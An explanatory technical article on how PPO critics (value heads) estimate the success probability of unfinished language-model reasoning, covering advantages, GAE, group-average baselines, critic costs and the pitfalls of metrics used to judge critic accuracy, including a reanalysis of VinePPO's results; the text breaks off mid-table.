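# How accurately learned value heads score unfinished language-model reasoning

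## What a value head predicts and how it is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs instead of giving it examples to imitate, as ordinary supervised training does. In outline, a language model training on mathematics problems writes answers, a program checks each final result, and an update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. The program scores an answer only once it is complete, so the score does not show which of the hundreds or thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) helped and which hurt. Researchers have long called this the credit assignment problem.

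Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, uses a second network, called the critic, to predict how likely an unfinished answer is to end correctly. If the prediction rises after a token, that counts in the token's favour. The critic takes about as much memory as the policy itself, so it is worth using only if it distinguishes between unfinished answers better than the average reward for the prompt does.

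### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and rewards. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how this usually applies to text generation. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, and the episode ends when the policy writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward is zero for every token except the last, where it is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

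The transition is deterministic, unlike in most games or robotics tasks, so all the randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens. A researcher can also return to any earlier state by feeding the same prefix back to the policy (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025, *VinePPO*), which isn't possible with a robot in mid-stride.

Treating the reward as a single value given at the end is a slight simplification. Early systems that learned from human preferences also subtracted a small penalty at each token for diverging from the original model, so their intermediate rewards were not zero. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) moved that penalty from the reward to the training loss, and some recent runs drop it altogether. A discount factor, γ, can also shrink rewards that arrive later. Responses have finite length, so work on language models commonly sets γ = 1, as *TPPO* (2026) does for problems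 with a right-or-wrong reward.

### Value and advantage

The return from a prefix is the sum of the rewards still to come. With one mark at the end and no discounting, this is just the final reward $R$, whichever prefix one starts from. The value of a prefix is the expected return if the current policy continues from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[R \mid s_t]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix just before token $t$, so $s_1$ is the prompt alone. With right-or-wrong rewards, the value is the probability of success. If the policy continues a half-finished solution ten times and six of the continuations reach the correct answer, the value of that half-finished solution is about 0.6. Ten samples only estimate the value, and the standard way to check a critic is to use the same procedure with more samples. If the reward is a graded score, the value is the expected score. For example, *T1* (2026), which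 trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out command-line tasks, awarded 0.05 points for each test that the finished work passed.

A value depends on both the prefix and the policy that continues it. A prefix with an arithmetic error may be very unlikely to lead to a correct answer under a policy that never rereads its work, but fairly likely to under one that does.

The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. Formally it is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after writing token $a_t$. Appending a token involves no chance, so $Q$ is the value of the next prefix, and the advantage becomes a simple difference:

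$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For the last token, $R$ replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. A token that raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% has an advantage of +0.3. The advantages in a response telescope, so they sum to $R - V(s_1)$. If the policy solves a problem 60% of the time, a correct response therefore has a total credit of 0.4. Credit assignment means determining how to divide that 0.4 among the response's tokens.

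Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated such advantages for whole reasoning steps by sampling continuations. One problem asked for a coordinate of the vertex of the parabola $y = -3x^2 - 30x - 81$. Two steps that completed the square had advantages of +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six steps had none. Another problem asked for $g(4)$, given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. The policy began computing $f(4)$ instead of finding the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, and that step had an advantage of −0.6. Most steps in their sample from MATH, a set of competition problems, changed the chance of success little or not at all. A good critic's predictions for such responses would stay nearly constant for long stretches and change sharply at a few steps.

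A step's advantage can differ from its logical quality, though. In a third example, about adding fractions, two routine, correct steps had advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. Sampling noise may explain some of this, but a correct step can also lead to a point where this policy tends to make mistakes.

PPO uses advantages as weights. Each update follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\Big]$$

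where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a_t$. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. PPO adds a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one round of updates.

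### Building and training a critic

The true values are unknown during training, and estimating them by sampling fresh continuations at every token would take a lot of computation, so PPO learns an approximation, $V_\phi$. The usual method starts from a pretrained language model, often the same checkpoint as the policy. It replaces the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a small single-output layer called the value head. In its simplest form, the value head computes $V_\phi(s_t) = w^\top h_t$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state (the vector of numbers that the network has computed by position $t$) and $w$ is a vector of learned weights. Starting from a pretrained model helps because its hidden states already contain a good deal of information about the text.

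*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that one pass of the critic over a complete response gives a prediction for every prefix in it. A reward model typically gives only one score for the whole response. The reward model also stays fixed during training, while PPO updates the critic after each batch of responses because the critic has to predict the success of the current policy, which keeps changing.

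The training loss is the squared error between the prediction and the return $G_t$ that followed, averaged over the $T$ tokens of each response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\Big]$$

A critic trained on labels of 0 and 1 can learn to output 0.6 because the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average label, which here is the success rate. For a prefix whose true value is 0.6, a prediction $v$ has an expected squared error of $0.6(v-1)^2 + 0.4v^2$, which is smallest at $v = 0.6$. However, a long prefix normally appears only once in training, with one label, so the critic can get the average right only by generalizing from other prefixes.

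*T1*, a recent example, uses a critic that is a second full copy of the 122-billion-parameter architecture, with a value head in place of the language head. The team trained the critic for one pass over a set of tasks before letting it influence the policy. They set its learning rate to 15 times the policy's because they reasoned that fitting known targets is an ordinary regression problem and tolerates larger steps.

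More generally, implementations compute the critic's target as the estimated advantage plus the critic's previous prediction. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the common case where the only reward comes at the end, γ = 1, and λ (a parameter covered in the next part) is also 1, the previous prediction cancels and the target at every position is $R$. A correct response of 2,000 tokens supplies 2,000 training examples, all labeled 1, even if the true value fell from 0.6 to 0.2 and then rose to 0.9. Each label is a fair draw from the outcomes that could follow its prefix, but all the labels within a response are identical, which affects what the critic learns about intermediate steps.

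### Generalized advantage estimation

With a perfect critic, the advantage of a token would just be the change in predicted value. With an imperfect one there is a choice about how far to trust the predictions and how far to wait for the actual result. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, turned that choice into a single dial, λ, between 0 and 1. Their method, GAE, begins with the one-step change

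$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$ and the value after the last token counts as zero. It then adds up this change and all later ones, with weights that shrink geometrically:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0, only the first term remains. When γ = 1, the estimate for any token but the last is then $V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$, the one-step change in predicted value. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the final reward minus the predicted value.

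Take a made-up response of four tokens that ends correctly, with predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 before the four tokens.

| Token | Predicted value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.30 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.50 | +0.69 | +0.70 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The second token halves the predicted chance of success. Its advantage is negative at λ = 0 but positive at λ = 1, because the response turned out well. Schulman and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a tradeoff between bias and variance. The λ = 1 estimate gives the right gradient on average however bad the critic is, because a baseline that depends only on the prefix does not shift the average gradient toward any token. But each estimate also varies with the randomness of everything that comes after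 the token. The λ = 0 estimate is usually much less noisy, but it is unbiased only if the critic is correct, and more data does not remove the bias.

The final reward enters the advantage of token $t$ with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$, so when λ is below 1, the weight shrinks with the token's distance from the end of the response. At λ = 0.95, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the default in most open-source PPO code, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of about 0.6%. Reasoning responses run to thousands of tokens, so at this setting the advantage depends almost entirely on the critic for most of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values between 0.95 and 1 and settled on 1, and *T1* also uses 1. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, increase λ with the response length $H$, setting $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$. For long responses this keeps the weight of the final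 reward at the first token near $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

Some PPO variants, including that of Wei and colleagues, use one λ for the policy's advantages and another, typically 1, for the critic's targets. The identical targets that Li and colleagues describe therefore also occur in runs where the policy uses a smaller λ.

### The group-average baseline

At λ = 1, the critic's prediction is used only as a baseline to subtract from the final reward. Other estimates of the expected reward can replace it. For example, a run that already samples several responses to each prompt can use their mean reward.

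*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on this basis. For $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A close relative is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought to language-model training. It compares each response with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation:

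$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Suppose three of eight responses are correct. Under GRPO, each token of a correct response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each token of a wrong one about −0.77. Under RLOO, the advantages are about +0.71 and −0.43. If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal in that round. RLOO leaves each response out of its own baseline, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Including it, as GRPO does, only shrinks $R_i$ minus the mean by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more because it changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

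Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the group average as an estimate of value for the starting state alone. In effect, these methods use the value of the bare prompt for every later prefix. In the parabola example, completing the square and copying out the final answer would get the same credit.

Ahmadian and colleagues defend this by arguing that, because the reward is given only for the complete response, it makes more sense to treat the whole response as one action than to define states within it. RLOO beat PPO in their experiments on summarization and helpful dialogue, but those tasks may have no single decisive step to find, so the results are weaker evidence about long derivations. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic for a different reason, that rewarding only the last token may make it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* added that later parts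 of a long response often revise or contradict earlier ones, which makes the final reward even harder to predict from a partial response.

### What a critic costs

*DeepSeekMath* also objected to the resources a critic requires, since it is typically about the same size as the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, estimates that a critic roughly doubles the memory a run needs. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and the optimizer data needed to train it at 112 GB. GRPO has no critic, so it needs two copies of the language model (the policy and a frozen reference) where PPO needs three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

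Training the critic also takes time. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) compared PPO with a variant that keeps an already trained critic frozen. Updating the critic took 151 seconds per step, nearly as long as the 160 seconds for the policy. Freezing it cut the whole step from 582 to 421 seconds, but memory use fell by only 9.4 GB per GPU because the frozen critic still had to be loaded.

A critic does not have to be as large as the policy. *HiPER* (2026) paired policies with moderately smaller critics on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and performance stayed competitive. The group average also takes a lot of compute when responses are long, because it requires several responses to every prompt.

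Critic-free methods dominate current practice, according to Yang and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues found conditions under which a critic saves more computation than it uses. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks. PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 responses per update, the two performed about equally, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less computation. However, their critics could see each task's grading tests and target state, which the policy could not. Ordinary critics lack this advantage because they see only the prefix.

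## How the accuracy of a value head is measured

A critic's training loss is a poor guide to its accuracy because each training label is a single outcome. For a prefix with a true value of 0.6, a critic that predicts exactly 0.6 still has an average squared error of 0.24, since every label is 0 or 1. The same loss could come from perfect predictions on uncertain prefixes or from bad predictions on easy ones. Distinguishing these cases requires a better estimate of each prefix's true value.

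### Monte Carlo reference values

The usual reference is a Monte Carlo value, the average reward of $K$ continuations that the policy writes from the same prefix:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}$$

It is right on average, but with right-or-wrong rewards any one estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

where $p$ is the true value. The error is largest at $p = 0.5$ and vanishes at 0 and 1, where all continuations end the same way. Halving it takes four times as many continuations.

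Kazemnejad and colleagues averaged 256 continuations at each reasoning step, and *TPPO* used 128 at each point it tested. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 20 for SVEB, its benchmark of value estimates. VinePPO, the training method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the critic with Monte Carlo values and uses only nine continuations.

This noise limits the score any critic can get. The table gives the limits for a critic that outputs the true value, at prefixes where that value is 0.5.

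| Continuations per prefix | Standard error of the reference | Perfect critic's mean absolute error | Perfect critic's predictions within 0.05 of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 88% |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0% |

The last entry is zero because nine continuations can only give multiples of one ninth, and the nearest to 0.5 are 0.44 and 0.56. The limits are less severe for prefixes whose outcome is nearly settled. At a true value of 0.9, the standard errors are 40% smaller than at 0.5.

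Li and colleagues drew more samples where the estimate was less certain. They started with 128 continuations and added 64 at a time until the 95% confidence interval had a half-width of at most 0.04, or until they had 256. Under the Wilson formula they used for the interval, sampling stops at 128 for prefixes with a success rate below about 5% or above about 95%. Prefixes between about 12% and 88% reach the limit of 256 without meeting the target, so reference values in the middle of the range are still the least certain.

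Good reference values take a lot of compute. *TPPO* compared two kinds of critic at five stages of training, using 512 responses for each critic at each stage, nine prefixes per response and 128 continuations per prefix, or about 5.9 million continuations in total. With a fixed amount of compute, testing more prefixes means testing each one less precisely. *TPPO* placed its prefixes every 10% of each response, from 10% to 90%, and Li and colleagues placed theirs every 5%. In a response of 8,000 tokens, a gap of 10% is 800 tokens. If the value rises by 0.3 and falls back within that gap, the test shows no change.

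A reference value is also valid only for the policy and sampling settings that produced it. Li and colleagues allowed each continuation up to 8,192 new tokens, which was their training limit for a whole response. A prefix late in a long response may therefore have had more room to finish in the test than in training, which would raise its reference value. The policy changes during training, so two critics from different runs normally score different prefixes with different true values. Chen and colleagues avoided this by freezing the policy and training only the critic. They also tested the critic on responses it had trained on and on new ones, because a critic can memorize how a particular response ended.

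### Average errors and the baselines to beat

Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and reference. It is easy to interpret, but it needs a reference averaged over many continuations. If the true value is 0.6 and the reference is a single outcome, a prediction of 0.6 has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a prediction of 1 has an expected error of 0.40, so an overconfident critic scores better than an accurate one.

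Squared error does not have this problem. If $v$ is the prediction, the expected squared distance from the reference is

$$(v-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The noise adds the same amount for every critic, so a researcher can estimate and subtract it. Squared error gives more weight to large misses, so an error of 0.4 on one prefix counts as much as errors of 0.1 on sixteen.

Kazemnejad and colleagues and *TPPO* also report the share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference. This measure treats a miss of 0.06 the same as a miss of 0.9. It also depends heavily on how many prefixes are already certain to succeed or fail. If 80% of the tested prefixes cannot lead to a correct answer and the other 20% cannot fail, a critic that always outputs 0 is within 0.05 of the reference on 80% of them and has a mean absolute error of 0.2.

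These numbers therefore mean little until one compares them with a trivial method's results on the same prefixes. The weakest baseline predicts the same value for every prefix. The best such constant is the average value under squared error and the median under absolute error.

A stronger baseline is the one GRPO uses, the mean reward for the prompt, which at least separates easy prompts from hard ones. Its precision depends on how many responses are averaged. Chen and colleagues averaged 40, which gives a standard error of 0.08 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. With the eight responses of a small GRPO group, the standard error would be 0.18.

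Another useful baseline is the reward of one fresh continuation from the prefix. It is an unbiased estimate of the value, but its expected absolute error is $2p(1-p)$, or 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. Chen and colleagues found that, for one 3-billion-parameter model, a single continuation had a larger mean absolute error than the prompt's mean reward in all five subject areas they tested, but for an 8-billion-parameter base model it had a smaller error in all five. Which baseline is more accurate can therefore depend on the policy, so a critic's error from one experiment is hard to compare with an error from another.

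### Explained variance

Explained variance puts the comparison with a constant into the score itself. Kazemnejad and colleagues define it as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j (q_j - v_j)^2}{\sum_j (q_j - \bar q)^2}$$

where $q_j$ is the reference for prefix $j$, $v_j$ is the prediction and $\bar q$ is the mean reference. A perfect critic scores 1, the best constant scores 0, and a critic worse than that constant scores below 0.

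A high score can come entirely from differences between prompts. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a critic outputs the prompt's success rate at every token. Half of all responses are correct, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The critic's mean squared error is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$. Its explained variance is $1 - 0.09/0.25 = 0.64$, although its predictions contain no information about individual steps.

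Explained variance is usually higher still when measured against Monte Carlo values. Differences between prompts contribute a variance of 0.16, while differences among prefixes of the same prompt contribute nothing at the start of a response and at most 0.09 at the end, when the outcome is clear. If the prefix differences contribute an average of 0.045 over the tested prefixes, the same critic has an explained variance of $0.16/0.205$, or 0.78. The critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained scored between 0.7 and 0.9, so those scores alone are not evidence that the critics had learned anything about steps.

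The score also depends on the mix of prompts. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the critic that outputs each prompt's success rate explains only 4% of the variance in outcomes. Chen and colleagues kept only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time, which removes many of the easy contrasts between prompts.

A further problem arises when a training run computes explained variance without Monte Carlo values. The critic's training targets are already in memory, so a log may use those instead. At λ = 1 these targets are just the final rewards, but for smaller λ, with γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the target is

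$$\hat G_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V_\phi(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t}R$$

Most of this target is a weighted average of the critic's own later predictions. A hypothetical critic could draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each response and output it at every token. With λ = 0.95 and responses of 2,000 tokens, its predictions would nearly equal its targets except close to the end, and its explained variance would be about 0.98. The same predictions would have an explained variance of −0.33 when measured against the final rewards of a policy that succeeds half the time. A high explained variance in a training log may therefore show only that the critic's predictions are close to its own later predictions.

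### Ranking responses and next steps

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a critic ranks responses. Li and colleagues average the critic's predictions over each response and calculate how often a randomly chosen correct response has a higher average than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random predictions give an AUC of about 0.5. Because only the order matters, a critic whose predictions are all far too high can still have a perfect AUC.

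A critic can also raise its AUC by telling easy prompts from hard ones. In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the critic that outputs the prompt's success rate has an AUC of 0.90. Its AUC would fall to 0.5 if only responses to the same prompt were compared. Even then, an average over the whole response includes the last tokens, where a critic may be able to detect that the answer is wrong, so a good AUC does not show that the critic could have predicted the failure earlier.

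Top-1 accuracy removes the differences between prompts by comparing only steps that follow the same prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from each prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest Monte Carlo value. A constant or a prompt mean gives all five steps the same prediction, so the baseline is random choice, which is right 20% of the time.

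The reference can rank the wrong step first. If one step has a true value of 0.55 and the other four have 0.50, estimates from 256 continuations per step rank the best step first only about 68% of the time, so even a perfect critic would score about 68% on such sets. It would score 20% on sets where all five steps are equally good. Top-1 accuracy also counts choosing a step that is worse by 0.01 the same as choosing one that ruins the solution.

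### Measuring rises and falls

Sign accuracy is how often the critic's prediction moves in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value between two points of a response. Guessing at random gives 50%. Noise is a bigger problem here because the Monte Carlo estimates at both points contribute to it. With 128 continuations at each point and values near 0.5, the measured change has a standard error of about 0.06. If the true value rises by 0.05, a perfect critic would agree with the measured direction only about 80% of the time. If the true value does not change, the measured direction is random and every critic scores 50%.

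*TPPO* deals with this by dividing each measured change by its estimated standard error:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the measured change, and $\text{SE}_1$ and $\text{SE}_2$ are the estimated standard errors of the Monte Carlo values at the two ends of the interval. A threshold of 0 drops only the intervals with no measured change. A threshold of 1 keeps only the changes larger than one standard error, which would raise the perfect critic's score in the example above to slightly over 90%.

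For ordinary PPO, the filter's lower threshold kept 67.5% of intervals at training step 100 and 48.6% at step 500. The higher threshold kept 40.4% and 32.7%. Two noisy estimates in the middle of the range rarely match exactly, so most intervals with no measured change probably had a value of 0 or 1 at both ends. The part of the responses that the score covers therefore changes during training.

A small change can pass the filter. A fall from 128 correct continuations out of 128 to 126 passes the higher threshold, but a rise from 64 to 71 does not. If kept, either change would count as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.

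Even the 50% baseline is right only if rises and falls are equally common. True values neither rise nor fall on average, but rises could still outnumber falls if a policy makes many small gains and a few large mistakes. If 60% of the measured changes were rises, a critic whose predictions rose at every step would score 60% without distinguishing between steps.

The intervals within a response are not independent either, because an overestimate at one point creates a false rise in the interval before it and a false fall in the interval after it. *TPPO* allows for this by resampling whole responses to calculate confidence intervals, though these still describe only the 64 prompts it tested.

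*TPPO* also compares advantages directly. At λ = 1, it subtracts the critic's prediction and the Monte Carlo value separately from the final reward, then checks whether the two results have the same sign. Matching signs are limited evidence of accuracy, because the final reward minus any number strictly between 0 and 1 is positive for a correct response and negative for a wrong one. The signs can therefore differ only if the prediction is outside that range or one of the advantages is exactly zero. *TPPO* also reports the cosine similarity between the two sets of advantages, which has a related weakness because both sets use the same final reward.

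The table compares two trivial critics in the example with prompt success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The first four measures are computed against final outcomes, and ties in the last two are broken at random.

| Measure | Always predicts 0.5 | Predicts the prompt's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.64 |
| AUC over responses | 0.50 | 0.90 |
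| Top-1 accuracy among five next steps | 20% | 20% |
| Sign accuracy, with rises and falls equally common | 50% | 50% |

### Splitting the error into two parts

Squared error can also separate a critic's mistakes about a response as a whole from its mistakes about the changes inside it. Li and colleagues derive the split as follows. Take $m$ prefixes from one response, and let $e_t = v_t - q_t$ be the critic's error at each. Write each error as the response's average error plus a remainder:

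$$e_t = \bar e + e_t^{\circ}$$

The remainders sum to zero by construction. Squaring gives $\bar e^2 + 2\bar e\, e_t^{\circ} + (e_t^{\circ})^2$, and the middle term disappears on averaging over the prefixes. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} e_t^2 = \underbrace{(\bar v - \bar q)^2}_{\text{response-mean error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\big[(v_t - \bar v) - (q_t - \bar q)\big]^2}_{\text{within-response error}}$$

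Suppose the true values at three points of a response are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the critic predicts 0.6 at each. The mean squared error is 0.07, of which 0.01 comes from the predictions being 0.1 too high on average and 0.06 comes from missing the rise in the true values. Averaging each part over all responses gives the split for the whole test set.

If a critic predicts the same value throughout each response, its within-response error equals the variance of the true values within responses. This variance is the natural baseline for within-response error. A critic that tracks changes in the true value has a lower error, and one whose predictions move in the wrong direction can have a higher one.

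Li and colleagues also measure the share of the predictions' total variance that lies within responses. A low share means that the critic's predictions change little within each response compared with how much they differ between responses. A high share is not necessarily good, because random fluctuations would also raise it. The within-response error avoids this problem because it compares each change in the prediction with the corresponding change in the reference.

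Monte Carlo noise inflates the within-response part of the squared error most. Independent errors in the references largely cancel in a response's average but remain in the differences between its prefixes. With 20 equally noisy references per response, 95% of the added squared error falls in the within-response part. Comparing a value head with the flat critic is fair only if the researcher scores both against the same references or subtracts the noise from both errors.

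## The first systematic test: value error and ranking of next steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues posted their VinePPO paper in October 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. GRPO and similar methods were getting good results while giving every token of a response the same credit, which was puzzling if fine-grained credit matters. The paper's explanation was that PPO's critics were too inaccurate to provide fine-grained credit. Its abstract says that critics "barely outperform a random baseline" at comparing alternative next steps. This summarizes the raw scores fairly, but they are harder to interpret than they look.

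### The experiment

The experiments covered two policies, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, and two datasets, MATH and the easier, grade-school GSM8K. Each of the four combinations began with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's training problems, and the critic started from the fine-tuned weights. PPO then made eight passes over the problems, with eight responses per problem in each pass, for a total of 64 per problem.

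Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively, searching over λ, the batch size, the number of updates per batch and other settings. They kept the combination that did best for RhoMath 1.1B on both datasets and reused it for the 7B model, so they did not tune the larger critic separately.

They scored both the critic's predictions and VinePPO's nine-continuation averages against the 256-continuation reference values. They apparently tested each method on responses from its own training run, since the plots for RhoMath 1.1B on MATH show PPO at steps 800 and 880 but VinePPO at steps 840 and 920. The two methods therefore estimated the values of somewhat different prefixes under somewhat different policies.

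### Size of the errors

The main results are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. The critic's mean absolute error was 0.11, compared with 0.03 for estimates from nine continuations. Few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference value early in training, but the share gradually rose to about 65%. For the estimates from nine continuations, the share stayed between 70% and 90% throughout.

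The critic also made large mistakes, often giving high predictions to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded and low predictions to promising ones. At the last checkpoint in the plots, its mean absolute error was between about 0.06 and 0.10, depending on the position in the response. If the error averaged 0.08, and 65% of predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, then the other 35% were off by 0.14 to 0.23 on average. Most steps change the true value by much less than that.

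### Most prefixes had nearly certain outcomes

The 70–90% figure for nine continuations is surprisingly high. Possible averages of nine results are one ninth apart, so no average is close enough to count when the reference value is 0.5. For any other reference value between 0.05 and 0.95, at most one average is close enough, and the probability of getting it is no more than 39%.

This puts a lower limit on how many prefixes had nearly certain outcomes. Let $f$ be the share of prefixes whose reference value is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and call these prefixes settled. Even if nine continuations always come close enough on settled prefixes, their overall hit rate $h$ satisfies

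$$h \le f + 0.39\,(1-f)$$

A hit rate of 70% therefore requires at least 51% of prefixes to be settled, and a hit rate of 90% requires at least 84%. The mean absolute error also suggests that most prefixes were settled. If the true values of unsettled prefixes are spread evenly, estimates from nine continuations are off by roughly 0.11 on average for those prefixes, so an overall error of 0.03 implies that only about a quarter of prefixes were unsettled.

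One of the paper's examples shows how this happens. The task is to find $a/b$, given that $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is pure imaginary. The policy had a 40% chance of success both at the start and after writing that it would expand the left-hand side. Once it had written the expansion correctly, every continuation succeeded, and the value stayed at 1.0 for the remaining three steps. Four of the six values in this response are therefore exactly 1.

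Strictly speaking, these limits apply only to VinePPO's run, but PPO started from the same policy and trained on the same problems, so its prefixes were probably similar. The critic's 65% may therefore also have come mostly from settled prefixes.

### What a trivial predictor would score

A critic that uses only the difficulty of each problem can reach an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, the range that Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that their critics were well trained. It can also match their critics on the other measures.

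Suppose that 61% of the tested prefixes are split equally between problems the policy always solves and problems it never solves. The other 39% come from problems it solves half the time, and the true values of these prefixes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A predictor that ignored the response and output each problem's success rate at every token would score close to the real critic on every headline measure.

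| Measure | PPO critic, DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH | Made-up predictor that ignores the response |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions within 0.05 of the reference | rises to about 65% | 65% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Explained variance | 0.7 to 0.9 (all four combinations) | 0.82 |
| Best of five next steps | near 20% for most of training | 20% |

The predictor would also make the kind of mistake the paper describes. On a problem the policy solves 90% of the time, it would output 0.9 even after the response had made an error it could not recover from.

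Errors can be large despite the high explained variance because the true values vary widely, with a variance of 0.185 in this example. An explained variance of 0.7 would leave a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.24, and even 0.9 would leave 0.14. Either error would be large enough to hide a difference of 0.05 between two possible next steps.

The example shows only that the headline numbers could come from knowledge of the problems alone. Kazemnejad and colleagues also plotted the group averages that GRPO and RLOO use against reference values. Both averages had larger errors (0.15 for GRPO and 0.18 for RLOO) than the critic. RLOO's average is the fairer comparison, because GRPO's includes the response's own reward, which reveals a little about the outcome.

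RLOO's average of seven other rewards is a noisy estimate of the problem's success rate. In the made-up example, that noise would raise the error only from 0.10 to 0.11, so it probably does not explain the whole gap between RLOO's 0.18 and the critic's 0.11. The critic probably got some information from the responses. The comparison would be stronger if all the methods had scored the same prefixes, because the RLOO run produced a weaker policy whose outcomes may have been less predictable.

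### Error along the response

The critic's error grew over the course of a response, while the error of estimates from nine continuations shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble the training data, but must generalize for later steps, which are more varied. They say the estimates from continuations improve because the policy becomes more deterministic as its context gets longer.

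The same increase in certainty could explain part of the critic's trend. As a response proceeds, its true value moves away from the problem's average success rate and toward 0 or 1. A predictor that ignores the response therefore becomes less accurate at every step, even if it has memorized nothing. The error of the made-up predictor above would start at 0 and reach about 0.2 by the end. The real critic's error stayed between about 0.06 and 0.10 at the last checkpoint, so it was probably less accurate than the made-up predictor at the start and more accurate at the end. Its better predictions near the end are some evidence that they depended on what the policy had written. The paper does not plot the error of a group average by position, which would have separated the two explanations more clearly.

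The plots for the other combinations show something the main text does not discuss. The ranges below are approximate because they come from the plots' scales. Each range covers all positions in the response.

| Policy and dataset | Critic's error, first checkpoint | Critic's error, last checkpoint | Nine continuations, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 0.15–0.30 (step 60) | 0.06–0.10 (step 960) | 0–0.03 |
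| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 0.10–0.30 (step 60) | 0.04–0.09 (step 600) | 0–0.01 |
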